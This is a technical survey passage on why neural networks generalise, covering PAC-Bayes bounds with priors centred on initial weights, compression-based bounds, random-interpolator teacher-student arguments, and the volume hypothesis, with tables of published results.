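Suppose a weight has a Gaussian prior with mean m and standard deviation s, and a Gaussian posterior with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Its KL divergence is

ln(s/τ) + [τ² + (μ − m)²]/(2s²) − ½.

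The logarithm grows as the posterior specifies the weight more precisely than the prior does, and the squared difference grows as the posterior's mean moves away from the prior's centre. For independent weights, the total divergence is the sum of the divergences for each weight.

Suppose a network has one million weights and is trained on 60,000 examples, and assume for simplicity that He's rule gives every layer the same standard deviation s. Suppose also that the trained network still works with noise of standard deviation s/10 added to each weight, so the posterior can have τ = s/10.

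| Prior | Typical distance of a trained weight from the prior's centre | KL per weight (nats) | Penalty √(KL/(2n)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| He's distribution: centre 0, standard deviation s | s | 2.31 | 4.4 |
| Centred on the starting weights, standard deviation s | s/10 | 1.81 | 3.9 |
| Centred on the starting weights, standard deviation s/10 | s/10 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Centred on the starting weights, standard deviation s/10 | s/100 | 0.005 | 0.20 |

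A penalty of 4.4 means 440 percentage points of error, so only the last row gives any information. Moving the prior's centre helps little by itself, because the KL divergence still includes a term of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, for each weight whose posterior is a tenth as wide as the prior's width s. Narrowing the prior to the posterior's width removes this term but makes the term for any movement of the weights a hundred times as large. The bound becomes useful only when training moves the weights much less than the noise they tolerate. When prior and posterior have the same width, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. In the last row that distance is 100 standard deviations, which gives 5,000 nats.

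One could also keep He's distribution as the prior and widen the posterior to s. That would lower the KL divergence to about 0.5 nats per weight and the penalty to 2.0, but noise as large as the weights would ruin almost any trained network.

### Why the prior may sit on the starting weights

A PAC-Bayes prior can be centred on the starting weights, even though training begins there, because a random number generator produces them without using the data. Once the seed is fixed, so are the starting weights, and a Gaussian centred on them is as independent of the data as one centred on zero. The bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ for each seed, and so also for a seed chosen at random.

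However, the resulting prior is no longer He's distribution. In the last row of the table, it is a Gaussian centred on one draw from He's distribution, with a tenth of the standard deviation. Averaging this prior over all possible draws gives a Gaussian around zero with variance 1.01s², which is almost He's distribution. The same posterior has a KL divergence of 2.3 million nats from that average, compared with 5,000 from the prior in the table, so nearly all of the reduction comes from knowing the starting point. A small bound of this kind is therefore evidence that training ended close to where it began, relative to the noise that the network tolerates, but not that He's distribution favours functions that generalise.

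### The first useful bounds

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this centring to obtain error bounds well below 100% for networks with far more weights than training examples. They trained the networks on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They drew the starting weights from a truncated Gaussian with standard deviation 0.04 and trained with SGD for 20 passes through the data. They then ran 200,000 steps of gradient descent on the bound itself, starting from the trained weights and adjusting the posterior's centre, its variance for each weight, and the prior's variance. The truncation causes no problem for the bound because the prior is an ordinary Gaussian centred on the drawn weights.

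To keep the bound valid while tuning the prior's variance, they restricted it to a grid fixed in advance and paid for the choice. At their initial setting the price comes to about 12 nats, which is negligible next to a KL divergence of several thousand. They estimated the training error of the posterior from 150,000 noisy copies of the network. The results, with errors in per cent, include:

| Hidden layers | Weights and biases | Test error after SGD | Test error of the noisy networks | KL (nats) | Bound |
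|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5,144 | 16.1 |
| 2 of 300 | 326,000 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 5,791 | 17.0 |
| 3 of 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 7,861 | 20.1 |
| 2 of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 8,558 | 22.3 |
| 1 of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 201,131 | above 100 |

These figures are tighter than McAllester's square root would allow. Dziugaite and Roy used a refinement by Langford and Seeger, which bounds the KL divergence between two coins, one landing heads with probability R̂(Q) and the other with probability R(Q):

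KL(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)]/(n − 1).

For the first network, the right side is about 0.094. The noisy networks have a training error of 2.8%, and solving for R(Q) gives an upper bound of 16.1%. The square-root form would give about 24.5%. The two bounds differ this much because a training error near zero is unlikely to occur by chance.

All the bounds on true labels are at least four times the measured error, and they apply to the noisy networks, not to the more accurate one that SGD found. The bounds still reflect the labels, because the KL divergence differs almost fortyfold between two networks of the same design, one trained on true labels and the other on random ones. A bound that depended only on the number of weights would be the same for both.

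Dziugaite and Roy justified the recentring by symmetry. Reordering the units of a layer changes the weights but not the function, and a prior centred on zero spreads its probability evenly over all the orderings. Random initialisation selects one ordering, which training is unlikely to change. Symmetry can be only part of the explanation because, as they also show, accounting for a finite set of symmetries lowers the KL divergence by at most the logarithm of their number. For the orderings of 600 units that is about 3,240 nats, whereas the million-weight example required a reduction of more than two million. The larger reason is probably that a trained weight's value still comes mostly from its random initial value.

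This experiment changed several things at once, so it was unclear which of them mattered. Pitas (2019), in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, separated them for networks with two hidden layers, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and simplified versions with the ten classes merged into five or two. Pitas first gave the prior and posterior the same variance for every weight, so that they differed only in their centres. On MNIST, moving the prior's centre from zero to the starting weights turned a useless bound into a useful one. Optimising a separate posterior variance for each weight then added little or nothing.

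That second result matters for a popular explanation of generalisation, which says that good solutions lie in flat regions where large changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. If this were the main reason for the useful bounds, fitting the variances to the shape of the region should have tightened the bounds. Pitas found two obstacles to this. The optimisation of the variances had not fully converged, and independent noise on each weight describes the region poorly. A posterior with correlated weights gave clearly better bounds when the training error was low to moderate.

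On CIFAR-10, every bound was useless regardless of where the prior was centred. Pitas suggests that these fully connected networks had overfitted badly. If their true error was large, any valid bound would also be large, except on an unlucky sample.

### How much probability the prior must give to good networks

In the million-weight example, the KL divergence grows with the number of weights, and this growth comes from using Gaussian posteriors. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that if any posterior is allowed, the best achievable value of most PAC-Bayes bounds in use depends only on the distribution of training error under the prior, meaning how often a network drawn from the prior misclassifies 1% of the training examples, 2%, and so on.

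The reason is simple. Take any posterior and look at all the networks with one particular training error. Sharing out the posterior's probability among them in proportion to the prior leaves the average training error unchanged and cannot increase the KL divergence. The best posterior therefore reweights the prior by a factor that depends on training error alone. For Catoni's bound this factor is proportional to e^(−R̂(w)/λ), and the bound becomes

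−λ·ln E_P[e^(−R̂(w)/λ)] + λ·ln(1/δ) + 1/(8nλ).

The architecture and the number of weights matter only through the average in the first term.

The best PAC-Bayes bound a prior allows depends on how much probability it gives to networks with low training error. In an example by Picard-Weibel and colleagues, a prior gives equal probability to two networks, one with no training error and one with 50% training error. With 500 examples, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the best bound is 6.2%. A prior concentrated on a single network with 10% training error gives 15.5%, although its average training error is lower than the first prior's 25%.

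How much probability is enough? If the expression above is to be no larger than a target G, rearranging it gives

E_P[e^(−R̂(w)/λ)] ≥ (1/δ)·e^(−G/λ + 1/(8nλ²)) ≥ e^(−2nG²)/δ.

The last step sets λ to 1/(4nG), the value that makes the requirement weakest. The average on the left is tiny unless the prior gives some probability to networks with low training error. Picard-Weibel and colleagues make this precise by proving that, for any α between 0 and 1, the prior must give probability at least α·e^(−2nG²)/δ to networks with training error at most G/(1 − α).

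For 60,000 examples, a target of 1.5% error and δ = 0.035, the exponent 2nG² is 27. With α = 0.1, the paper concludes that the prior must put a mass above 5.3 × 10⁻¹² on networks with less than 1.65% training error (the formula gives 1.67%). For targets below about 0.53%, this bound cannot certify the target error with any prior.

A mass of 5.3 × 10⁻¹² is about one network in 190 billion. Whether that is a lot depends on what one expects of an untrained network. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compare it with priors for MNIST that use no information about the labels. A prior that always sorted the digits perfectly into ten groups, but assigned the ten labels to them at random, would be right once in 3.6 million draws, far more often than needed. With twenty perfectly sorted groups, each labelled at random, the probability would be around 10⁻²⁰, which is far too small. Guessing the label of every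 image separately would succeed with probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

This requirement is specific to Catoni's early bound, as Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge. Under the Langford–Seeger form, a posterior restricted to networks with no training errors could give a bound of 1.5% with a KL divergence of about 890 nats. The prior would then need a mass of only about 10⁻³⁸⁸ on such networks, which the twenty-group prior would easily exceed. So the figure of 5.3 × 10⁻¹² does not show that initial distributions are inadequate priors for MNIST. The theorem behind it raises a more general and more serious problem. If random networks fit the true labels no more often than they fit random labels, no choice of posterior can give a better bound for the true labels. A useful certificate therefore always requires a prior that already suits the data, even though the proof treats the prior as arbitrary.

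### Learning the prior from part of the data

An obvious way to give good networks more prior probability is to train a network on part of the data and centre a narrow Gaussian prior on the result. María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained some of the tightest bounds this way in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*. In Lotfi and colleagues' comparison, learning the prior lowered the bound from 21.7% to 1.5% on MNIST and from 90% to 16.7% on CIFAR-10.

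Such bounds are valid, but they explain very little, because the learned prior has already done most of the generalising. Anyone who trains a network on the first part of the data can also use the second part as an ordinary test set and compute a confidence limit for the error. Picard-Weibel and colleagues did this for fourteen published certificates from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, including these (all figures in per cent):

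| Data and network | PAC-Bayes certificate | Limit from an ordinary test | Measured test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.79 | 2.24 | 2.02 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.55 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, prior trained on 50% | 19.54 | 17.44 | 16.88 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, prior trained on 70% | 16.67 | 15.60 | 14.90 |
| Electricity | 22.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The ordinary test gave the better bound in thirteen of the fourteen cases, all except Electricity. Picard-Weibel and colleagues call PAC-Bayes in such experiments "an unduly complex way to get test bounds". They also point out that a tight bound needs a narrow prior, which keeps the posterior very close to the prior.

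Lotfi and colleagues ran into the same problem in their experiments. Their method adjusts how much the network may change after the prior is trained, and they report that the best bounds with learned priors came from allowing no change. Their bounds of 1.4% on MNIST and 16.6% on CIFAR-10 are in effect validation results with a confidence limit. The PAC-Bayes version still has one advantage, which is that it can cover a final network trained on every example, while a test on held-out data cannot. Someone who only needs a guarantee and has examples to spare is better off with the test.

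### Compression from a known seed

The critique does not apply to a prior chosen without using the training data, because the bound then has to account for all of the learning. Lotfi and colleagues found that one such prior, which favours networks with short descriptions, gives useful results beyond MNIST.

They write the weights as

θ = θ₀ + A·w,

where θ₀ is the usual random starting point, A is a fixed random matrix, and w is a list of d trainable numbers, with d much smaller than the number of weights. Training changes only w. They then round each entry of w to one of a few learned levels, and continue training to repair the damage. Finally they encode the rounded numbers, using fewer bits for the more common levels. For MNIST the best setting was 1,000 numbers with seven levels each. Seven levels need at most 2.8 bits per number, so the whole description takes about 3,000 bits, or 0.4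 kilobytes.

The prior gives a network with shortest description length K a probability proportional to 2^(−K). Every network with a finite description therefore has positive probability, so the posterior can put all its mass on one network and the KL divergence stays finite. If that network has a description of l bits, the divergence is at most l·ln 2 + 2·ln l. The bound then applies to a single network instead of an average over noisy copies. However, that network is the compressed one, which may make more errors than the network one would normally train.

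This prior conditions on the random seed. Whoever decodes the description already has θ₀ and A, so the description can leave them out. Including the seed would add only a few dozen bits, but listing hundreds of thousands of random starting weights would take far more bits than the rest of the description. As with Dziugaite and Roy's prior, He's distribution (or any similar rule) supplies the starting point but not the preference among networks. This prior gives more probability to networks that can be reached from that point in a few coarse steps. The description must also record the settings chosen by search, such as d and the number of levels, which adds a few bits.

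The bounds, in per cent and at 95% confidence, compare as follows:

| Data set | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, prior fixed in advance | Lotfi and colleagues, prior fixed in advance | Lotfi and colleagues, learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21.7 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | – | 93.5 | 40.9 |

The bounds in the third column are weaker than those in the last, but they are more informative about learning. The CIFAR-10 bound of 58.2% is far above the error of a good network, but it is below the 90% error of random guessing, and no training image influenced the prior. Starting from weights trained on ImageNet is also permissible, because ImageNet is a different dataset, and it lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 35.1%.

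The bounds also change in the right direction when the data change. Convolutional networks compressed better than fully connected ones of the same size on CIFAR-10, but lost this advantage when Lotfi and colleagues scrambled the order of the pixels. With shuffled labels the bound was 100% at every d, which a counting argument explains. Short descriptions are few, so at most a fraction 2^(1−c) of all possible labellings can be described in c fewer bits than the plain list of labels takes. A network and the corrections for its mistakes together describe the labels, so a network that fits random labels almost certainly needs about as many bits as the labels themselves. For the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10 that is 20.3 kilobytes, whereas the best network for the true labels took 8.6 kilobytes, including corrections.

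Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept that this prior is data-independent and gives enough probability to good networks. They credit the success to compression, not to PAC-Bayes theory, which only converts the description length into a bound. This objection seems right but mild, because explaining generalisation requires showing which networks are favoured and why training finds them, and no inequality could do that by itself.

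### Tight bounds that miss the trend

A bound can also be tight for the wrong reason. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, recomputed the compression bounds for different amounts of training data and examined the training error and the KL term separately. The compressed network's training error was large and rose with the number of examples until it nearly matched the test error, while the KL term hardly changed. They conclude that the bound mostly measures the error added by compression, since an ordinary network trained on the same images makes almost no training errors.

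The point about training error is serious. The flat KL term is weaker evidence, because a description of d numbers with a fixed set of levels has nearly the same length whatever the data. When Lotfi and colleagues chose d separately for each data set, the description did grow with difficulty, from 0.4 kilobytes for MNIST to 1.2 for CIFAR-10 and 4.1 for CIFAR-100. They report a different weakness in their method. Larger networks had slightly longer descriptions and so had weaker bounds, although in practice larger networks usually generalise better. On CIFAR-10, the best bound came from a network with only slightly more weights than training examples.

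Bounds based on the size of the weights do worse. Zhang and Louis tested a widely used PAC-Bayes measure, with its prior centred at zero, on a 50-layer residual network. It gave almost the same value for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose test errors differ greatly. Normalisation layers also let the weights grow without changing the function. Zhang and Louis prove that, with these layers, for any training run with a constant learning rate there is another with an exponentially growing learning rate that computes the same function at every step but has far larger weights. Any measure based on weight size gives different values for the two runs, even though their errors are identical.

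These failures come from measuring the divergence between distributions over weights. The divergence between the corresponding distributions over functions is never larger, and is usually much smaller, because many weight settings give the same function. But it is very hard to compute for a trained network with noise added to its weights. The comparison by Zhang and Louis included a bound that used the initial distribution over functions directly, through the probability that a random network fits all the training labels. This bound did rank the three data sets correctly, and it followed the fall in error as the training set grew.

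## Conditioning the initial distribution on the training data

Guess and check learns without gradients by drawing networks from the initial distribution until one gets every training label right. The network it returns is called a random interpolator. In Bayesian terms, it is one draw from the posterior for a likelihood that is 1 when a network fits all the labels and 0 otherwise. The number of draws needed depends on the probability that a random network fits all the labels, and it is astronomical for a useful network. But because the method doesn't use gradient descent, the random interpolator's error on new examples shows what the architecture and the initial distribution contribute on their own.

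### How a lucky guess can generalise

Let p be the probability that a draw gives the right label for every possible input. Such a network fits any training sample, so the networks that fit always have a total probability of at least p. Now take a network whose expected error is above ε. It gets n independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). Averaged over samples, the networks that are this bad and still fit therefore have a total probability of at most e^(−εn). Dividing one by the other, the chance that guess and check returns a network with error above ε is at most

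e^(−εn)/p.

Setting this chance to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)]/n.

For p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 60,000 examples, ln(1/p) is 230, so the error is about 230/60,000, or 0.38%. Requiring 95% confidence raises it to 0.39%. The formula does not include the number of weights.

A PAC-Bayes bound gives nearly the same figure. The KL divergence of the random interpolator from the prior is exactly ln(1/p), where p is now the probability of fitting the actual training sample. With no training errors, the Langford–Seeger form of the bound limits the average error to 0.41%.

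Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, instead treat the random networks as a list fixed before the data arrive. The search will stop after roughly 1/p networks, so guess and check in effect picks from a list of that length. The complexity penalty for picking from a fixed list is the logarithm of its length.

The error guarantee depends on the probability p only through ln(1/p), so it can still be useful when p is as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. It becomes useless when ln(1/p) is comparable to the number of examples. For 60,000 random two-class labels, p would be around 2^(−60,000), and the formula gives an error bound of 69%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The running time depends on 1/p itself, so a p of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would require about 10¹⁰⁰ draws.

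### A small network inside a large one

Buzaglo and colleagues use a counting argument to explain why p should be as large as 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for a network with a million weights. Suppose a small network, the teacher, labels every input correctly. A large network, the student, can then compute the same function in a huge number of ways, because most of its weights do not affect its output once a few others have the right values.

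Take networks with one hidden layer and no biases, and let every weight take one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The student copies the teacher if some of its hidden units have the teacher's weights and all its other hidden units have outgoing weight zero. The incoming weights of those other units are then free. With d₀ inputs, w hidden units in the teacher and W in the student, copying fixes d₀·w incoming weights and W outgoing ones, so

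ln(1/p) ≤ (d₀·w + W)·ln Q.

For example, suppose the networks have 784 inputs, the teacher has ten hidden units, the student has 1,000, and each weight has four possible values. Copying the teacher into the student fixes 8,840 of the student's 785,000 weights and leaves the other 776,160 free, so at least 4^(776,160) students compute the teacher's function. The bound on ln(1/p) is then 12,255 nats, which with 60,000 examples limits the error to about 20%. Counting all the student's weights would instead give over a million nats and no guarantee. Doubling the student's width raises the error limit by only 2.3 percentage points. The number of possible values per weight matters more, since 32-bit weights would raise the bound on ln(1/p) to 196,000 nats, which is too large for a guarantee.

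In deeper networks, the units that copy the teacher must also have zero weights on the outputs of all the spare units in the layer below. This requires about w·W fixed weights per layer, and Buzaglo and colleagues put the total very roughly at the geometric mean of the student's size and the teacher's. If each unit has its own multiplier, as in networks with normalisation layers, setting that multiplier to zero switches a spare unit off, and the number of fixed parameters per layer falls to about w² + 2W. Similar formulas apply to convolutional networks, with channels in place of units.

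The weak point is the assumption of a perfect teacher, because no known network labels even MNIST without a test error, so nobody can determine w directly for a real data set. Buzaglo and colleagues instead calculated how small a perfect teacher would have to be for their bound to match the error of a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, which is about 25%. With two-bit weights, the teacher would need to have 5% of that network's channels in each layer, or about 159,000 parameters. It seems optimistic to expect such a teacher to exist, given that the full-sized network still gets a quarter of the images wrong. Buzaglo and colleagues also cover imperfect teachers, but the number of examples needed then grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

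Buzaglo and colleagues also have one result for continuous weights, which comes closer to He's distribution than a uniform choice among Q values does. It covers a single hidden layer of leaky ReLU units without biases, where the weights into each unit have a random direction and a fixed length. With many inputs this is nearly the same as drawing the weights from a Gaussian, because the length of a Gaussian vector then hardly varies. If no training input lies within an angle α of the boundary where a teacher unit switches on, a student unit whose direction is within α of the teacher's switches on for the same inputs. A random direction falls that close with a probability of roughly (sin α)^(d₀), so ln(1/sin α) replaces ln Q in the bound. For generic inputs, however, Buzaglo and colleagues measured angles close to the limits of numerical precision, which makes this bound no better than the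 one for quantised weights.

### The teacher's size as a property of the data

The size of the smallest good teacher depends on the data and not on the student. In *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, Dziugaite and Roy (2025) use it to measure how complicated a data set is. They give a short PAC-Bayes proof of Buzaglo's result, then extend it from random interpolators to Gibbs posteriors, which reweight the prior by training error in the same way as the best posterior for Catoni's bound. A Gibbs posterior allows some training errors, so the teacher no longer has to be perfect. For any teacher, the sampled network's error is at most about the teacher's error plus a penalty for the teacher's size.

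Let C(ε) be the size of the smallest network with expected error ε. A larger teacher makes fewer errors but needs more data, so the best size depends on how fast C grows as ε shrinks. In slides on the same work, Dziugaite and Roy list the resulting rates for n training examples. If C grows like ε^(−k), the error falls like n^(−1/(k+1)). For example, if halving the error takes a teacher twice as large, then k is 1 and a hundred times as much data cuts the error tenfold. If C grows only like a power of ln(1/ε), the error falls almost like 1/n. If C grows exponentially in 1/ε, the error falls like 1/ln n.

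They also reverse the argument to infer complexity from measured error. The errors of real networks usually fall slowly as data increase. If they fall more slowly than n^(−1/(k+1)), then C must grow faster than ε^(−k), which would give a lower bound on the complexity of a standard benchmark. This assumes that trained networks do at least as well as random draws from the Gibbs posterior, which needs to be tested experimentally.

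### Continuous weights, depth and wrong labels

With continuous weights, exact copies of the teacher have probability zero, so Madhow and Wang (2026) count near-copies instead in *Deep lifts*. Their student is a ReLU network of width W and depth D, with weights and biases uniform between −M and M, and their teacher has width w and depth d.

In a near-copy, the weights that implement the teacher's computation may vary slightly around the teacher's values. Every spare unit has a bias close to −M and receives almost no input from the units that implement the teacher, so its pre-activation is negative and ReLU outputs zero. The weights leading out of spare units can therefore take any value. Each of the roughly W spare units in a layer must have w small incoming weights, so there are again about w·W constraints per layer. Since all the constrained weights can vary slightly, the near-copies fill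 a region with positive probability.

The resulting error is at most of order

w·d·W·D/n,

leaving out logarithms and a factor for the numbers of inputs and outputs. The theorem concerns networks that output numbers. The student has to match every training value to within a tolerance τ, and an error is a new input on which it misses by more than τ. (Madhow and Wang prove similar rates for classification.) The factor d is there because small changes in the weights can grow exponentially through the teacher's d layers, so the room for each weight may have to shrink exponentially, and its logarithm in proportion to d. For a teacher that damps such disturbances, this factor largely goes away.

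The rate shows how the error scales, but the bound is too loose to guarantee a small error in practice. With a teacher of width 10 and depth 3 and a student of width 1,000 and depth 10, w·d·W·D is 300,000, so a useful guarantee would require millions of examples, even ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Wrong labels are a harder test, because an interpolator has to reproduce them. Madhow and Wang let an adversary change m of the n training values by a limited amount, and get an error of order

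W·(w·D + m)·d/n.

The proof attaches a second, small network to the teacher. This network produces a narrow spike at each changed example and is zero almost everywhere else. It stores about m/D spikes per layer, so the student has to be wide enough to hold them. If a fixed share η of the labels is wrong, the bound stops falling at a level of order W·η. With 1% wrong labels and a width W of 100, that level is already 100%. The guarantee therefore helps only if corruption is very rare or the network is very narrow. It also holds only over a range of sample sizes, because a factor of ln n eventually makes the bound grow again.

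Madhow and Wang's box has the same limits in every layer, with M at least 1, whereas the limits of He's distribution depend on the fan-in and are usually much smaller. This probably matters little in the noiseless theorem, because the bound depends on M only through its logarithm, but with wrong labels M has to grow like a power of n. The difference in biases is a bigger obstacle, because the proof uses large negative biases to switch off spare units, and He's rule sets every bias to zero.

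*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) keeps Gaussian weights and uses a scaling like that of µP, in which the output is an average over N hidden units. It measures the difficulty of a target by ln(1/p)/N for very large N, where p is the probability that a draw approximates the target to a given accuracy. Its version of the copying argument replaces each teacher unit with many noisy clones. For bit-string inputs and a fixed depth, the paper proves that a Gibbs posterior can learn a target from polynomially many examples exactly when a network of polynomial size can represent it. The Gaussian-process limit does not have this property, because it needs more than polynomially many examples to learn some parity functions that small networks can compute. So although µP's untrained outputs are all close to zero, its rare draws still favour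 some functions over others in a way that helps learning. The theorem requires a bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU.

| Result | Distribution of the weights | Main conditions | Order of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzaglo and colleagues | uniform over Q values, including zero | perfect teacher, any depth | w·W·D·ln Q/n |
| Buzaglo and colleagues | random directions, nearly Gaussian | one hidden layer, no biases, inputs away from the teacher's boundaries | [w·d₀·ln(1/sin α) + a term proportional to W]/n |
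| Madhow and Wang | uniform between −M and M | ReLU with biases, teacher accurate to τ/2 | w·d·W·D/n |
| Madhow and Wang, m wrong labels | the same, with M growing with n | student wide enough to store the errors | W·(w·D + m)·d/n |
| Vaintrob and Hänni | Gaussian, output averaged over units | bounded activation, fixed depth, bit strings | small with polynomially many examples |

### Random interpolators against SGD

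These theorems give conditions under which a random interpolator generalises, but leave open whether it does so as well as a trained network. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) argued in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* that it roughly does. They ran guess and check on two-class problems with very few images and found test accuracies similar to those of SGD at the same loss. They concluded that weight settings which generalise well fill far more of the low-loss region than those which generalise badly, a claim known as the volume hypothesis, and that any bias from SGD itself is secondary.

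Comparing networks at the same loss takes some care because the loss depends on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the last layer's weights by ten changes none of the predicted labels, but lowers the loss if the network already classifies every example correctly. Chiang and colleagues therefore divided each network's output by the product of the norms of its weight matrices.

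Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the agreement to a poor initialisation. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart with 16 training images, and collected 2,000 networks that fit those images for each method. When they drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check reached 82.8%. With He's rule, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

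For LeNet's second layer, which has a fan-in of 6 × 25 = 150, He initialisation gives uniform limits of ±0.2, so the original weights there were five times too large. Large weights produce large outputs, which make the loss almost zero once every training label is right. The gradients then vanish, and SGD stops with its decision boundary still close to the training images. Guess and check avoids this problem because it checks only the labels.

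Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random interpolators, which already fit every training example. Further training improved almost all of them. Networks that generalise as well as those trained with SGD must therefore be rare among the networks that fit 16 images.

Peleg and Hein also objected to how the loss was normalised. The size of a weight matrix is a poor measure of how steeply the network's output changes with its input, and the mismatch depends on the width. Chiang and colleagues had found that random interpolators at a given normalised loss improve as networks widen. When Peleg and Hein divided by an estimate of the output's steepest slope instead, the trend reversed. They therefore relied on the average accuracy of all networks that fit the training data, which needs no normalisation.

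By that measure, widening the network improved SGD's results but barely changed those of guess and check. This held for LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adding layers made random interpolators worse, and made SGD worse or left it the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, though only for training sets of up to 32 images. The probability of fitting the training images stayed constant as the width grew. The copying theorems allow ln(1/p) to rise in proportion to the width, so they are probably too pessimistic, at least when there are few examples.

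These results count against the claim that SGD's preferences are secondary, but they do not show that the initial distribution contributes little. A network selected only for fitting 16 training images still labelled 83% of new images correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

### Larger training sets

Guess and check is impractical for much larger training sets. If each predicted label were uniformly random, fitting 32 two-class images would take about four billion draws on average, and fitting 30 images from ten classes would take 10³⁰. Larger experiments need methods from statistical physics, which estimate how much of weight space has a given training and test performance without having to find those weights by random guessing.

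Studies of this kind supported the volume hypothesis. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) found that the most typical states of a small network at a given training performance had much higher test accuracy than ordinary trained states, and that their accuracy rose with depth. *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the density of weight settings by simulating the weights as moving particles. According to the summary of its results in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), low-loss settings in many tasks were most common at test scores that matched or exceeded those of carefully tuned SGD. In one task the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

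Pakman and colleagues noticed that one side, Peleg and Hein, had used at most 32 training images, while the other, Yang and colleagues, had used large training sets. They therefore measured the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1 to make the counting possible.

Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, estimates g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. It starts with the same guess for every pair and takes a random walk through weight space, flipping a few weights at a time. It accepts a move with probability

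min(1, g(old pair)/g(new pair)),

so the walk drifts towards pairs that it believes to be rare. After each step it multiplies the estimate for the current pair by a factor f, which makes that pair less attractive. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, f moves closer to 1 and the process repeats, until the estimates hardly change. The longest run took 645 hours. With A set to a perfect training score, the value of Q at the peak of g is the test accuracy of a typical random interpolator.

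The table gives test accuracies in per cent for the base model, which has one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and about 76,000 weights. Gradient descent used all the training images at each step, and SGD used small batches.

| Data | Training images | Random interpolator | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
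| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

On MNIST, the lead of gradient descent shrinks from 30 points to 13.5. It also shrinks between 30 and 600 images in the wider and deeper models, though not always steadily. The peak of g also sharpens with more data, so random interpolators differ less from one another. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's relative influence grows as data accumulate.

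This is a plausible way to reconcile the earlier results, but the experiments stop well before the two methods reach the same accuracy. The accuracy gap also shrinks partly because both accuracies are rising towards 100%. On MNIST, the typical random interpolator made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, but on Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

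The binary weights are another reason for caution. They may not matter much for the random networks, because in wide layers without biases neither the scale of the weights nor the shape of their distribution has much effect on the labels. But gradient descent cannot take small steps between +1 and −1, so Pakman and colleagues trained with BinaryConnect, which adjusts underlying continuous weights and uses only their signs to compute the output. It is unclear how much this handicaps training, but a handicap would make the gap look smaller than it is in ordinary networks.

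They also question the volume hypothesis as an explanation. Which regions of weight space generalise well depends on the true labels, so the volume of those regions is not a property of the network alone. They consider the simplicity bias of random networks more fundamental, and think good solutions have a large volume only when the target is simple in the same sense.

### The probability of drawing a trained language model

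Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate how likely the initial distribution was to produce a trained network, or one that behaves almost identically. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million parameters, their estimate is 1 in 10 to the power 3.6 × 10⁸, a one followed by 360 million zeros.

Scherlis and Belrose count a network as almost identical to the trained model if the KL divergence between their predictions averages at most 0.01 nats over about 11,000 tokens of text. They move from the trained weights in a random direction and search for the distance r at which the divergence reaches 0.01. Under a uniform measure on the weights, the volume of the surrounding region would be proportional to the average of r^N over all directions, where N is the number of parameters. That volume can be infinite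 because some weights have no effect on the test inputs. They therefore weight each point by its density under the initial distribution, which turns the volume into a probability.

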